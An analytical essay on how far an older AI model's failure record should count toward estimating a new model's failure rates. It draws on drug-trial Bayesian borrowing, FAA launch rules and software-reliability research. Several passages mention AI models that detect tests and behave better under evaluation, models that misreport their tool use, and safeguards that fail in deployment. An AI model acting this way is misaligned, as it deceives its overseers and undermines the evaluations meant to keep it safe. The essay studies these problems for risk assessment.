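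*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) gives an example from a trial of the drug secukinumab. The trial's analysts had placebo results for 179 patients from eight earlier trials. They summarized these results as a beta prior equivalent to 11 responders and 32 non-responders, so the 179 patients counted as 43. In the new trial, one of six placebo patients responded, which is the most likely result under that prior.

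Suppose instead that four of the six had responded. The old-data prior gives this result a probability of 0.043, while a uniform prior gives it 0.143. If the analyst had started with equal weights, the weight on the old data would fall from 50 to 23 percent, and the estimated response rate would be 55 percent, compared with 31 percent under the old-data prior alone. With only six patients, though, the starting weight still matters. An analyst who started with 90 percent on the old data would still have 73 percent on it and would estimate a response rate of 39 percent.

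Analysts can use the same probabilities to check for prior-data conflict, which occurs when the new data would be surprising if the prior were right. They calculate how often the prior would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For four or more responders out of six, the probability is about 5 percent, which is only a mild conflict.

A new model's early results could differ much more clearly from the old record. Suppose the old record supports a prior of 20 failures in 100,000 responses, and the new model fails 10 times in its first 10,000, where the prior predicts two failures. Under that prior, the probability of ten or more failures is about 1.5 in 10,000. If a mixture starts with equal weight on the old-data prior and a vague prior equivalent to half a failure in 2,500 responses, these results reduce the weight on the old data to about 1 percent. The mixture then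 gives an estimated failure rate of 8.3 per 10,000, compared with 2.7 from the old-data prior alone.

On release day, however, there are no new data to contradict the old, so both weights are still the ones the developer chose. They also change slowly at first. In this example, 1,000 responses without a failure would lower the weight on the old data from 50 to 49 percent. If a failure is rare and severe, the evidence that the old data no longer apply may be the accident the developer was trying to prevent.

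### What drug regulators ask for

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, that lists the age of earlier data and changes in medical care since they were collected among the factors that affect their relevance. It cites GBM AGILE, a trial platform for the brain cancer glioblastoma, where proposed analyses use data from control patients in other periods and model how outcomes changed over time.

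The guidance uses children's trials to explain why discounting is needed. If a company gave adult results full weight, those results could meet the usual standard for success on their own, and would often outweigh the children's results whatever they were. A long record of past AI failures, pooled at full weight, would outweigh a developer's tests of a new model in the same way.

FDA divides discounts into static ones, which borrow the same amount whatever the new data are, and dynamic ones, which adjust to the new data. A power prior with a fixed power is static, and a mixture prior is dynamic. FDA notes that dynamic methods can protect against prior-data conflict but require more choices to be justified, and it calls the choice of weights the main difficulty with mixtures. FDA wants companies to fix the prior in advance, simulate a plausible range of conflicts, and test how far the conclusion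 depends on the strength of borrowing.

Fixing the prior in advance matters because an AI developer benefits from a favorable result. If it chose how much to discount older data after seeing early results, it could pick a discount that made the new model look acceptable.

### Rockets that have not flown

American launch rules require an estimate of a new vehicle's probability of failure before any data on it exist. eCFR's *Probability of failure analysis*, the current text of Title 14, section 450.131, requires the estimate for a vehicle with fewer than two flights to account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once a vehicle has two or more flights, the estimate must account for all of them in a statistically valid manner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) announced in March 2026 that all launch and reentry licensing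 now falls under Part 450, which contains this section.

The rule doesn't define "similar circumstances", but the FAA's draft circular *Probability of Failure Analysis* suggests that operators compare the vehicles and the developers' experience, staff turnover and approach to reliability. Developers that "fail fast" generally lose more early flights than those that try to remove weaknesses before launch. An operator can give each past flight a weight from 0 to 1, which amounts to a power prior with a separate power for each flight.

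A new stage or a switch from piloted to autonomous control can reduce the weight given to a launch vehicle's earlier flights, but minor changes, such as a refined guidance algorithm, should not. The FAA treats the change from SpaceX's Falcon 9 v1.0 to v1.1 as a significant upgrade that may make earlier flights less relevant. A fix after an accident usually doesn't reduce the weight, although an operator with enough evidence that the fix works may use a lower one. By the same standard, an AI developer couldn't discount its old failures just by announcing a better safeguard.

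The draft also includes a conflict check. After each failure, the operator counts the flights since the previous failure and should reconsider the method if the count is below 1/(1.5 × P), where P is the predicted failure probability. At a predicted 5 percent, two failures within 13 flights would trigger a review. The check detects only failures that come too often. An operator may drop the similar vehicles from the estimate only when its own vehicle's record is long enough to show that it is different.

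FAA's example data show that a failure estimate depends heavily on which vehicles count as similar. New operators lost 19 of 67 vehicles, or 28 percent, on the first two flights of a new design. FAA splits these flights into three groups based on whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. The highest-risk group had 10 failures in 14 flights, or 71 percent, while the others had 4 in 27 and 5 in 26. FAA concludes that the highest-risk group is distinct and that the other two are too alike to separate. An operator in the highest-risk group that used the 28 percent average would understate its risk by more than half.

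Historical records appear to have been a better guide to the risk of first flights than engineering models. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, an abstract in NASA's archive, reports that new vehicles failed significantly more often in early flights than probabilistic risk assessments had predicted. Those assessments typically described a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience had removed many early causes of failure. The paper therefore starts from historical launch records.

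There is less evidence that the historical rates themselves fit. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space, counts 11 first flights of small launch vehicles, four of which failed. The FAA's average failure rate of 28 percent would predict about three failures. But four failures in 11 flights are compatible with any failure rate from about 11 to 69 percent. The two counts may also include some of the same flights, and neither is a forecast made before launch and checked afterwards.

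The failure rate of similar vehicles can also change over time. A writer in The Space Review argued that launches from the start of the Space Age should not be used to estimate the failure rate of modern vehicles, because engineers have learned since then. Seradata, a company that tracks launches, found that half of brand-new rockets since 1990 had been lost on their first flight, but only three of ten since 2000, and suggested that new rockets were becoming more reliable. The drop could be due to chance, since even at a true failure rate of one half, ten flights would produce three or fewer failures about 17 percent of the time.

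Rocket analysts can manage with such short records because first flights fail so often. The FAA had 19 failures from 67 flights. A chatbot failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses would usually not appear in a sample of 67.

### Where the discount comes from

FAA leaves its weights largely to judgment, and FDA allows for a formal survey of experts. The discount can also come from data. One method estimates the power together with the failure rate. Oddly, this method can discard old data completely but can't pool them completely with the new data, even if the two data sets agree perfectly and grow without limit. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and Held, 2022) shows this for normal and binomial data. *ANPP* (2024) cites a further result, that the estimated power goes to zero if the data sets differ at all. Reznik considers this second behavior correct,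 because as the record grows, the best power approaches zero while the amount borrowed stays near its cap. Either way, the method needs data from the new system, so it can't set the discount on release day.

The remaining source is past variation. In 2006, Chen and Ibrahim derived a formula, which *ANPP* also recounts, that links the power to the variance between studies. For successive AI releases, the corresponding quantity is s², and estimating it requires several past transitions between releases.

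Suppose a developer has four releases, knows all their failure rates exactly, and finds a typical step of 0.5 across the three transitions. If the steps are normal with mean zero, the 90 percent confidence interval for s runs from 0.31 to 1.46, so the predecessor's record could be worth anywhere from 0.13 to 10 failures. With a single transition, the interval runs from 0.26 to 8, which is too wide to be useful. Twenty transitions would narrow it to between 0.40 and 0.68, and the record's worth to between 1.7 and 5.8 failures. At the pace of the four ChatGPT releases that Williams and colleagues analyzed, twenty transitions would take about four years, and the developer's training methods would probably have changed by then.

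The estimate is even harder to make for rare failures. If two successive releases each have four recorded failures, chance alone produces an apparent step of about 0.7. The analyst has to subtract this noise, and often nothing measurable will remain. The analyst would then have to estimate the drift in severe failures from the drift in common ones.

A developer could get more transitions by combining categories of failure. Twenty categories tracked over four releases give 60 transitions, but these carry less information than 60 independent ones because one training change can affect many categories at once. Combining categories also brings back the exchangeability assumption, now applied to changes in failure rates rather than the rates themselves. The developer must assume it has no reason to expect some categories to change more than others, which is hard to defend for tool misuse in a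 release that adds new tools.

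## The case that each new model must be judged afresh

Skeptics of past failure data believe that a new model is a new design, and that an old design's failures are evidence only about the old design. They therefore wouldn't try to estimate how much to discount the old data. Engineers developed this position before modern AI, when they had to decide how far to trust aircraft and nuclear reactor software that had just changed.

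### Faults in the design

Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, describe software as "pure design". It doesn't wear out, so every failure comes from a design mistake. A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Failures look random only because nobody knows which inputs will arrive or where the faults are, and that uncertainty is enough to make failure rates meaningful.

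A valve's failure record applies to the next valve because the two share a design and the same physical causes of failure. A program's record also applies to other copies of that program, if people use them in the same way. But a changed program can have new faults that the old program's record can't include. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the British nuclear industry took the strictest approach, treating any changed program as new and giving it no credit for the old one's record.

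Judging a new model from scratch takes a lot of testing. If a program fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p, this chance must be at most 1 percent, which requires about 4.6/p demands. A claim of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,600 failure-free demands, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes 46,000. A claim of 1 in 100,000 would take 460,000, more than the average number of conversations per release that Williams and colleagues had for ChatGPT. A developer can test a new model afresh for common failures, but would usually have to release it to get enough data on rare ones.

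A Bayesian calculation in Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, leads to the same difficulty. They use a gamma prior worth a failures in b hours. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability that the program runs for another t hours without one is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an analyst with no prior belief, a program that has run for time t₀ without failure has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failure. It would therefore take a million hours of failure-free testing to give the program an even chance of running another million hours without failure. An analyst whose prior has a = 1 and b = 1,000,000 gives the program that even chance before testing begins. A thousand hours of successful tests then raise b only to 1,001,000, so nearly all the analyst's confidence comes from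 the prior.

A skeptic who rejects past data gives up the main support for any claim about rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini accept this and conclude that nobody can validate such claims for complex software before long use. They describe two ways regulators dealt with this limit. Under British nuclear guidelines, safety-critical software was never assumed to have a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand. The standards for civil airliners set no numerical requirement for software errors and relied on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini consider insufficient.

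They allow past products to count as evidence when the new one is highly similar, but they know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers transmit the pilot's commands. Even if the products are similar, a short history supports only a modest claim. An analyst who knows nothing beforehand about the success rate and sees n successes in n attempts should give the next attempt a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's last four releases all met a safety target, the next has a 5/6 chance of meeting it and a 1/6 chance of missing it.

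Outside software, engineers can build trust by changing little at a time and leaving each version in service long enough to collect a convincing record. AI developers do neither when they replace a model after a few months with one that differs in many ways. The skeptic's case is therefore stronger for AI models than for most of the software that Littlewood and Strigini had in mind.

But a new design's faults overlap with the old one's more than the argument implies, and some of the evidence comes from the same paper. In several experiments, different teams wrote versions of one program in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Using the versions together improved reliability, but much less than it would have if they had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were harder than others for every version.

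A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. If 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on half the hard inputs and none of the easy ones, each version fails on 0.5 percent of all inputs. But on an input where the first version failed, the second fails half the time, a hundred times its average rate. Successive AI models from one company probably have more in common than those programs did, because they usually share training methods and much of their data. An old model's failures are therefore some evidence about where the new one will fail, although a skeptic could fairly reply that nobody knows how strong that evidence is.

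### Failure modes that nobody listed

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. They write that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can broadly identify the ways a system fails before they assign probabilities. They give three reasons why this approach suits AI badly: general-purpose systems can fail in new ways that are hard to enumerate, improvements in capability can suddenly shift the probabilities, and the harm depends heavily on how people behave and where they deploy the system.

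Wisakanto and colleagues add that a modern AI system's decision rules are opaque, and that fine-tuning or a new release can change them. They suggest that, for a traditional risk assessor, modeling such a system is like modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. They would have assessors place each risk in a coarse band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of calculating a precise probability from past failures.

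Wisakanto also co-wrote the workshop paper, so the two opinions are not independent. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature for *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and reached a similar view. They found that historical data are sparse or absent for some risks, particularly unlikely and severe ones, and that the lack of relevant history makes it harder to estimate the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

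All three papers explain why an old failure rate might predict a new one badly, but none of them measures how badly. Jackson and colleagues also consider mainly catastrophic risks. A developer that wants to know how often its chatbot will misreport its use of a tool has far more past data to draw on than someone estimating the risk of an AI-enabled biological attack. The skeptic's position is much easier to defend for biological attacks than for misreported tool use.

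### Failures that training has removed

Developers act on the failures they find. If a model deceives users about its tools, the developer will try to train its successor not to. The old model's failure count then describes a problem the developer has already worked on, so a skeptic can reasonably ask why it should affect the estimate for the new model.

The same question arises with ordinary software, since programmers also repair faults as they find them. Reliability engineers answer it with growth models, which use the times between past failures to estimate how often the repaired program will fail. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a command and control system under test had run for 74,364 units of time by its 130th failure, an average of one failure per 572 units. The growth model estimated that the next failure would come after another 1,054 units.

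An analyst who pooled the whole record would therefore have overstated the current failure rate by a factor of 1.8. Ignoring the record because programmers had already dealt with every failure in it would have been a worse mistake, because the analyst would have had no reason to expect a 131st. Using only recent data would also have worked, since the last 30 failures average one per 1,078 units, close to the growth model's figure. Repaired failures are useful evidence because they show how often unrepaired ones keep appearing.

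Growth models suit AI less well than they suit a program under test. They fit a trend to one program as it gradually improves, and most assume that repairs succeed. But a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the resulting loss of reliability has no upper limit. They report that in some large systems, reliability leveled off after many repairs, at which point another repair was as likely to make the program worse as better.

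The faults that remain at that stage may each be very rare. In one set of data, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. That would be negligible on a single machine, but a service that runs 100,000 copies of a program accumulates 5,000 years of running in under three weeks. A widely used AI model could therefore keep failing in ways its developer never saw in testing, even after training had removed every failure on the developer's list.

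Williams and colleagues found that most of the failures OpenAI tracked in ChatGPT were still of familiar kinds. This gives some reason to think that training does not remove familiar failures altogether from one release to the next. The evidence is weaker than it may appear, because a developer mostly counts the kinds of failure it already knows about.

A developer can also adjust the old failure count to account for new training. For example, a previous model might have failed 50 times in 100,000 responses, with 40 of those failures in a category that the new training targets. If tests show that the training prevents nine in ten of those 40, the developer should expect about 4 + 10 = 14 failures in the same number of responses. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the tests and leaves out any failures that the training creates, but it is still based on better information than an assessor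 would have without the old count.

### Two meanings of zero

A record with no failures can mean that failures are rare or that they were impossible. Nuclear data on check valves are a clear case of the first. These valves let water through in one direction only, and Idaho National Laboratory has counted no failures to open in 44,791 demands. With the Jeffreys correction, the estimated failure probability is 0.5/44,792, or about 1.1 in 100,000. The zero is informative because any of those valves could have stuck, so each demand was a real chance to fail.

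An old AI model may have a clean record because it lacked the ability to do the harmful thing. A model that can't break into a computer network will have no break-ins on its record, however poor its safeguards. If its successor can break in, 44,791 clean responses from the old model give no upper limit for how often the new one will.

A longer clean record doesn't help, and it can be evidence that the old model was simply unable to commit the failure. Suppose an analyst gives even odds that the old model could not commit the failure or that it did so once in 10,000 responses. If it failed at that rate, there would be only about a 1.1 percent chance of seeing 44,791 responses without a failure. After seeing that record, the analyst should be about 99 percent sure that the old model lacked the ability. The record no longer applies once the new model has gained that ability.

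Abilities often improve gradually, and in that case the old model's record of zero failures is still evidence about the new one, but weaker evidence than it seems. If the old model could have carried out the harmful action in only 1 percent of its responses, the record contains about 448 chances to fail. The Jeffreys estimate becomes 0.5/449, or 1.1 failures per 1,000 chances. A new model that could carry out the action in half of its responses, and was no more inclined to, would fail 5.6 times in 10,000 responses. That is fifty times the rate the analyst would get by counting every old response as a chance to fail.

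To apply this correction, the developer must measure what the old model could do, not just what it did. If testers get the old model to perform the action in a controlled setting, they know it had the ability, and its clean record in use deserves some weight. If they fail, they learn less, because as Wisakanto and colleagues stress, failed attempts to demonstrate an ability do not prove its absence. Wisakanto and colleagues expect testers to miss some of a system's abilities more often than not. The analyst may therefore be unable to tell whether the old model could have performed the action, in which case the cautious choice is to give its clean record no weight.

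New abilities can also combine with old ones. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that many risks come from unexpected interactions between two or more abilities. Ten abilities make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more that don't appear in the previous release's record. Most of the new pairs will probably be harmless, but the old failure counts can't show which.

History may still indicate how often a new kind of failure appears. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind in four ChatGPT releases. If each release counts as one trial, the Jeffreys estimate is 1.5/5, or a 30 percent chance that the next release brings another. Four releases are too few to support that figure with any confidence, and it doesn't show how harmful the new failure would be. But it gives a developer a reason to reserve part of its estimate for failures it has never seen, and an assessor who ignored the history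 would have to guess how large that part should be.

### Testing and use

An assessor who doesn't use failure data from earlier models has to rely mostly on tests of the new one, which skeptics also have reasons to distrust. Littlewood and Strigini say that one usually cannot extrapolate from a digital system's failure-free operation in one context to a similar context. In their 1993 paper, they note that the same operating system's reliability differs greatly from site to site, and that nobody knows how to describe the difference between two environments well enough to predict its effect.

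AI adds a further problem because a model may recognize that it is being tested. Wisakanto and colleagues report that red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, increasingly struggle with models that detect tests and adapt to them. They also warn that safeguards that work in testing may fail in deployment. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe shared the concern about models that recognize tests. They welcomed the move toward more realistic evaluations, such as the cyber ranges of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone.

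If models behave better when they recognize a test, that weakens fresh testing more than it weakens the old deployment record. The predecessor's failures happened in real use, where there was no test to recognize. Although that record describes a different model, tests of the new model may leave out the conditions in which it will fail. Someone who distrusts tests and also discards deployment data has very little evidence left for estimating the new model's failures.

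Records from past releases can show how much failure rates in tests differ from those in use. If the last three models each failed about four times as often in use as in tests, the developer has a reason to multiply the new model's failure rate in tests by about four. Littlewood and Strigini cite an industrial project in which later operation confirmed the reliability that engineers had predicted from tests. Such checks require records of earlier products in use, so a developer has a good reason to keep them even if it never uses an old failure rate as a prior.

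The conditions of use can also change with the model. Littlewood and Strigini observe that office software often changes the way people work, so its operating environment isn't stable. People may similarly give a more capable AI model harder tasks and check its work less often. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses some of this uncertainty by requiring developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should cover improvements made after the assessment, tests that fail to show what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and past releases are an obvious source of evidence for setting it.

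### What a fresh estimate draws on

Forecasters who work from base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past, can accept that a new model may differ greatly from its predecessor. They reply that the base rate makes the difference easier to see. If the predecessor failed 20 times in 100,000 responses and an assessor predicts 100 failures in the same number for the new model, the assessor is claiming a fivefold increase and can be asked to explain it. Perhaps the new model will do twice as many risky tasks and fail two and a half times as often on each. Others can then check the two factors separately. Without the predecessor's figure, they can't tell whether a prediction of 100 is pessimistic or optimistic.

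Jackson and colleagues review a method of this kind. To estimate the risk from AI-enabled attacks, Murray and colleagues first use historical data to establish how much harm occurs without AI assistance. They then ask experts how much a model's abilities, as measured by benchmarks, would change each step of an attack. The experts still have to judge what is new, but they don't have to guess how common such attacks already were.

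The reply works only where there is a base rate to adjust. If the old model had no failures because it lacked the ability to cause them, multiplying its failure rate won't give a useful figure. A broader reference class may help, such as how often human attackers succeed at the same task. But the assessor must then judge whether the new model resembles a person, which is harder than judging whether it resembles the old model.

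Someone who rejects every reference class must still produce a number or a range, and usually turns to experts for it. Those experts learned from earlier systems. Jackson and colleagues write that expert judgment necessarily relies on data such as evaluations or real incidents, and that experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have nothing to calibrate on. Some researchers now ask language models to act as experts, but the models' answers largely reflect their training data, which is also a record of the past. Past failures therefore still influence the estimate, but nobody has written down which ones the expert had in mind or how much weight they received. Ziosi and colleagues consider the proper use and limits of expert elicitation for advanced AI underexplored.

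An expert's answer implies a weight. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 1 failure in 10,000 responses, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the distribution is lognormal, the logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation of 1.4, and a gamma prior with the same relative spread has a weight of 0.16 failures. A developer would get the same weight if it knew the predecessor's failure rate exactly and believed that rates typically change by a factor of four with each release. In effect, an expert who gives this range holds the same kind of prior as an analyst who heavily discounts old data.

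On this view, the demand to judge each model afresh is a claim that failure rates change a great deal between releases. A developer can test that claim for common failures, because a chatbot produces enough of them within weeks of release. Before each release, the developer can ask its assessors to estimate the failure rates, and later compare both their estimates and the previous-rate baseline with the actual rates. If the fresh estimates are no more accurate than the baseline after several releases, the assessors have no good reason to leave the old rates out. This test is not possible for catastrophic risk, because Jackson and colleagues are right that nobody can validate a risk model against catastrophes that have not happened.

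## The case for carrying evidence over under a stated assumption

Past failure data can count toward a new system if the assessor first states how likely it is that the new system fails no more often than the old one. To use this no-worse-than assumption, the assessor has to put a number on the risk that skeptics raise, that a changed design has new faults. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what the assumption implies and pointed out that regulators already use it informally. American makers of medical devices can get simplified approval for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. But Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had put a number on their confidence in such a claim.

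IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, object that small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, so the old record is still relevant evidence, only a little less so. It is difficult to work out how much less relevant the record becomes.

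### Adding up the doubts

Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure that the old model's failure rate is below a limit b, and 95 percent sure that the new model fails no more often than the old one. If both beliefs are true, the new model's rate is also below b. The chance that at least one is false is at most 10 + 5 = 15 percent, whether or not the two beliefs are independent, so the developer can be at least 85 percent sure that the new rate is below b.

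The doubts add up if the developer relies on the same evidence through several releases. After five replacements, each with 95 percent confidence, the total doubt is 10 + 5 × 5 = 35 percent, which leaves 65 percent confidence. If the doubts were independent, the confidence would be 70 percent, so the simple sum is only slightly more cautious here. After 18 replacements, the total doubt reaches 100 percent and the sum no longer guarantees any confidence.

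A developer can stop the doubts from accumulating by measuring each release in use. If a few weeks of data restore its confidence to 90 percent, the next replacement again lowers it from 90 percent to 85. This works for common failures, but when a failure is rare and severe, the developer may replace the model several times before it has enough data to restore that confidence.

### Reporting the worst prior

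Conservative Bayesian inference shows how bad the new system might be if one of the beliefs is false and how much testing would help, neither of which the sum of doubts shows. The assessor chooses a quantity to report, such as the expected failure rate, and writes down only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, so the assessor updates all of these priors on the test results and reports the worst resulting value.

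In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. These doubts add up to 11 percent. Under the worst prior, the new system fails on every demand in those 11 percent of cases, so the expected failure rate before any tests is also about 11 percent.

Ten tests without a failure reduce the expected failure rate to 0.5 percent, because a system that always fails could not have passed any of them. The worst prior now gives the 11 percent to a system that fails about one time in ten, which could have passed all ten tests by luck. After 1,000 clean tests, the expected rate is 1.04 in 1,000, but it cannot fall below 1 in 1,000 however many tests the new system passes. The assessor said only that the old system was probably no worse than that, so the worst prior sets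 both systems at exactly that rate.

An assessor with a fuller record of the old system can do better. In the next table's example, the old record supports a beta prior of 0.9 equivalent failures and 900 successes, with a mean failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. The second column gives the ordinary Bayesian estimate from using the old system's prior for the new one. The last two columns give worst-case results from Littlewood and colleagues. All rates are expected failures per 10,000 demands.

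| Clean tests of the new system | Old prior used directly | Worst case, certain it is no worse | Worst case, 90% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 1.1 |

Even if the new system is certain to be no worse than the old one, using the old prior directly is not cautious enough. After 100,000 clean tests, it gives a failure rate only a third of what would be safe to assume. Using the prior this way assumes that the new system has the same chances as the old one of being very good, very bad or anything between, and tests quickly rule out the very bad cases. In the worst case, the old system was very bad and the new one is better by only enough to pass the tests. Testing doesn't rule out that case, so the safe estimate stays high. This affects both pooling and discounting, since both usually end with the analyst applying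 a prior from old systems directly to a new one.

With 90 percent confidence, the rate again has a floor, at 0.86 per 10,000. The worst prior puts the 10 percent of doubt on the cases where the old system performed best, because doubt does the most harm there.

The worst prior also depends on the question, so the method's conservatism is relative, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. A prior that gives the worst expected failure rate may not give the lowest confidence that the rate is below b, so an analyst who reuses it to estimate that confidence can get an answer that is too optimistic.

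### Earlier products and the chance of perfection

Engineers of simple safety systems can sometimes remove the floor by claiming some chance that the old system has no faults. In the first example, a 50 percent chance of no faults would bring the worst expected rate down to 3.7 in 100,000 after 10,000 clean tests.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, propose learning about the chance that a program is perfect from earlier products of the same development process. They treat each product as a random draw from all the programs the process could have produced, some of which are perfect. An assessor can see that a product ran for a long time without failing, but not that it is perfect, so even a good history leaves some doubt about how often the process produces perfect programs.

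No current chatbot could plausibly be perfect, but a simple safeguard around it might be, such as a fixed block on network access. The same paper cites a result by Littlewood and Rushby for systems that stay safe if either of two parts works: the system's failure rate is at most the first part's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the second part is imperfect. If a model attempts a forbidden request in 1 of 1,000 jobs, and the block has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the expected rate of successful forbidden requests is at most 1 in 100,000 jobs. A developer could reasonably carry over some of its confidence in an unchanged block to the next model. But a clean record against the old model would be little evidence about flaws that only a more capable model could find.

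### How much testing the old record saves

The savings in testing are clearest for self-driving cars, because developers update them often and serious accidents are rare. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a developer that wants to be 95 percent sure that its car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before road testing, the developer is 90 percent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. It then needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under a standard method that uses no prior.

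Now the developer releases a new version after the old one has driven those 69 million miles. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99 percent confidence, it needs about 19 million miles, more than a quarter of the original test. At 80 percent confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what it would need if the developer ignored the old version and started again with the same 90 percent belief about the new one. By the paper's formula, the old record reduces the testing needed only when confidence is above about 95 percent.

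Zhao and colleagues explain that extra evidence can increase the amount of testing needed because the two calculations start from different beliefs. The fresh assessment assumes 90 percent confidence that the new version meets the ambitious safety goal. The calculation that uses the extra evidence replaces this with the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

A developer could hold both beliefs. Salako and colleagues analyze this case with a slightly stricter target of one death per 100 million miles, for which a fresh assessment takes 75.5 million miles. If the old version has driven that far and the developer is 95 percent sure that the new one is no worse, their formula requires about 51 million new miles, which is about a third less testing than a fresh assessment.

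Evidence from an earlier context may replace few new tests, even when the system hasn't changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer, assuming 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 percent, where it levels off. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

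The paper supports the 90 percent by comparing driving conditions. Difficult scenarios make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, which is good evidence that summer is easier, but the paper doesn't derive the 90 percent from these figures. It leaves changes to the system itself, such as software updates, to future work, although these matter more to an AI developer than changes in conditions.

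Littlewood and colleagues also compare their results with a standard test. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that the new system is no worse than the old one needs 100,000 clean tests to support a failure rate of 1.14 in 10,000, while the standard method needs 40,394. An assessor who is certain of this needs 100,000 clean tests to support a rate of 2.63 in 100,000, while the standard method needs about 175,000. The comparison is rough because their worst-case figures are expected rates and the standard ones are 99 percent confidence limits. Still, the old system's record helps much less than one might expect unless the assessor has very little doubt about the replacement.

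### When a clean record is too long

A longer clean record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. In the case with both beliefs, Salako and colleagues find that the old record helps most at 460 million miles, when the new version needs about 17 million miles of its own by their formula. If the old version had driven 7.55 billion miles without a death, the new one would need about 87 million, more than in a fresh assessment.

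This happens because the assessor left a 5 percent chance that the new version is worse, without saying in which cases. The worst prior assigns that 5 percent to the case in which the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. This case becomes more likely as the old version's clean record grows. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that a very good version rarely has an inadequate successor. They agree that this is rare, but nothing the assessor said rules it out, so they advise the assessor to look for further evidence that does. For AI models the case is realistic, because an old model's clean record may only reflect the lack of an ability that its successor has.

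These results also assume that neither version has failed and that failures are independent. The first assumption suits severe failures that a developer has never seen, but most chatbot failures are common enough to count. When the old failure rate is well known, nearly all the remaining doubt is about how much the new version changes it. The second assumption is doubtful when many users send similar requests, because one fault can then cause thousands of failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if tests may be correlated, a run without failures can give less confidence than a run with a few. A developer that replays a million similar prompts may therefore have far less evidence than a million independent tests would provide.

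### The assumption in AI governance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons. The developer can do this only if it foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur and knows of no difference between the models that would increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk.

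The benchmark condition makes the rule much narrower than its name suggests. A frontier model that is clearly more capable than its predecessor in a dangerous field will usually fail the condition, so the rule mainly helps developers releasing smaller or cheaper models. The condition is sensible for risks that depend on ability, but it is less useful for a failure such as misreporting tool use, because a model with lower scores could easily misreport more often.

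The July 2025 text also requires developers to update a model's safety report when they have reason to think its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must normally send an update at least every six months. They can skip the regular update if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk they identified. They also don't need independent outside evaluators for any risk on which the model qualifies. Developers who rely on the assumption can therefore skip a check that could have shown it to be false, and the code doesn't specify how confident they must be before relying on it.

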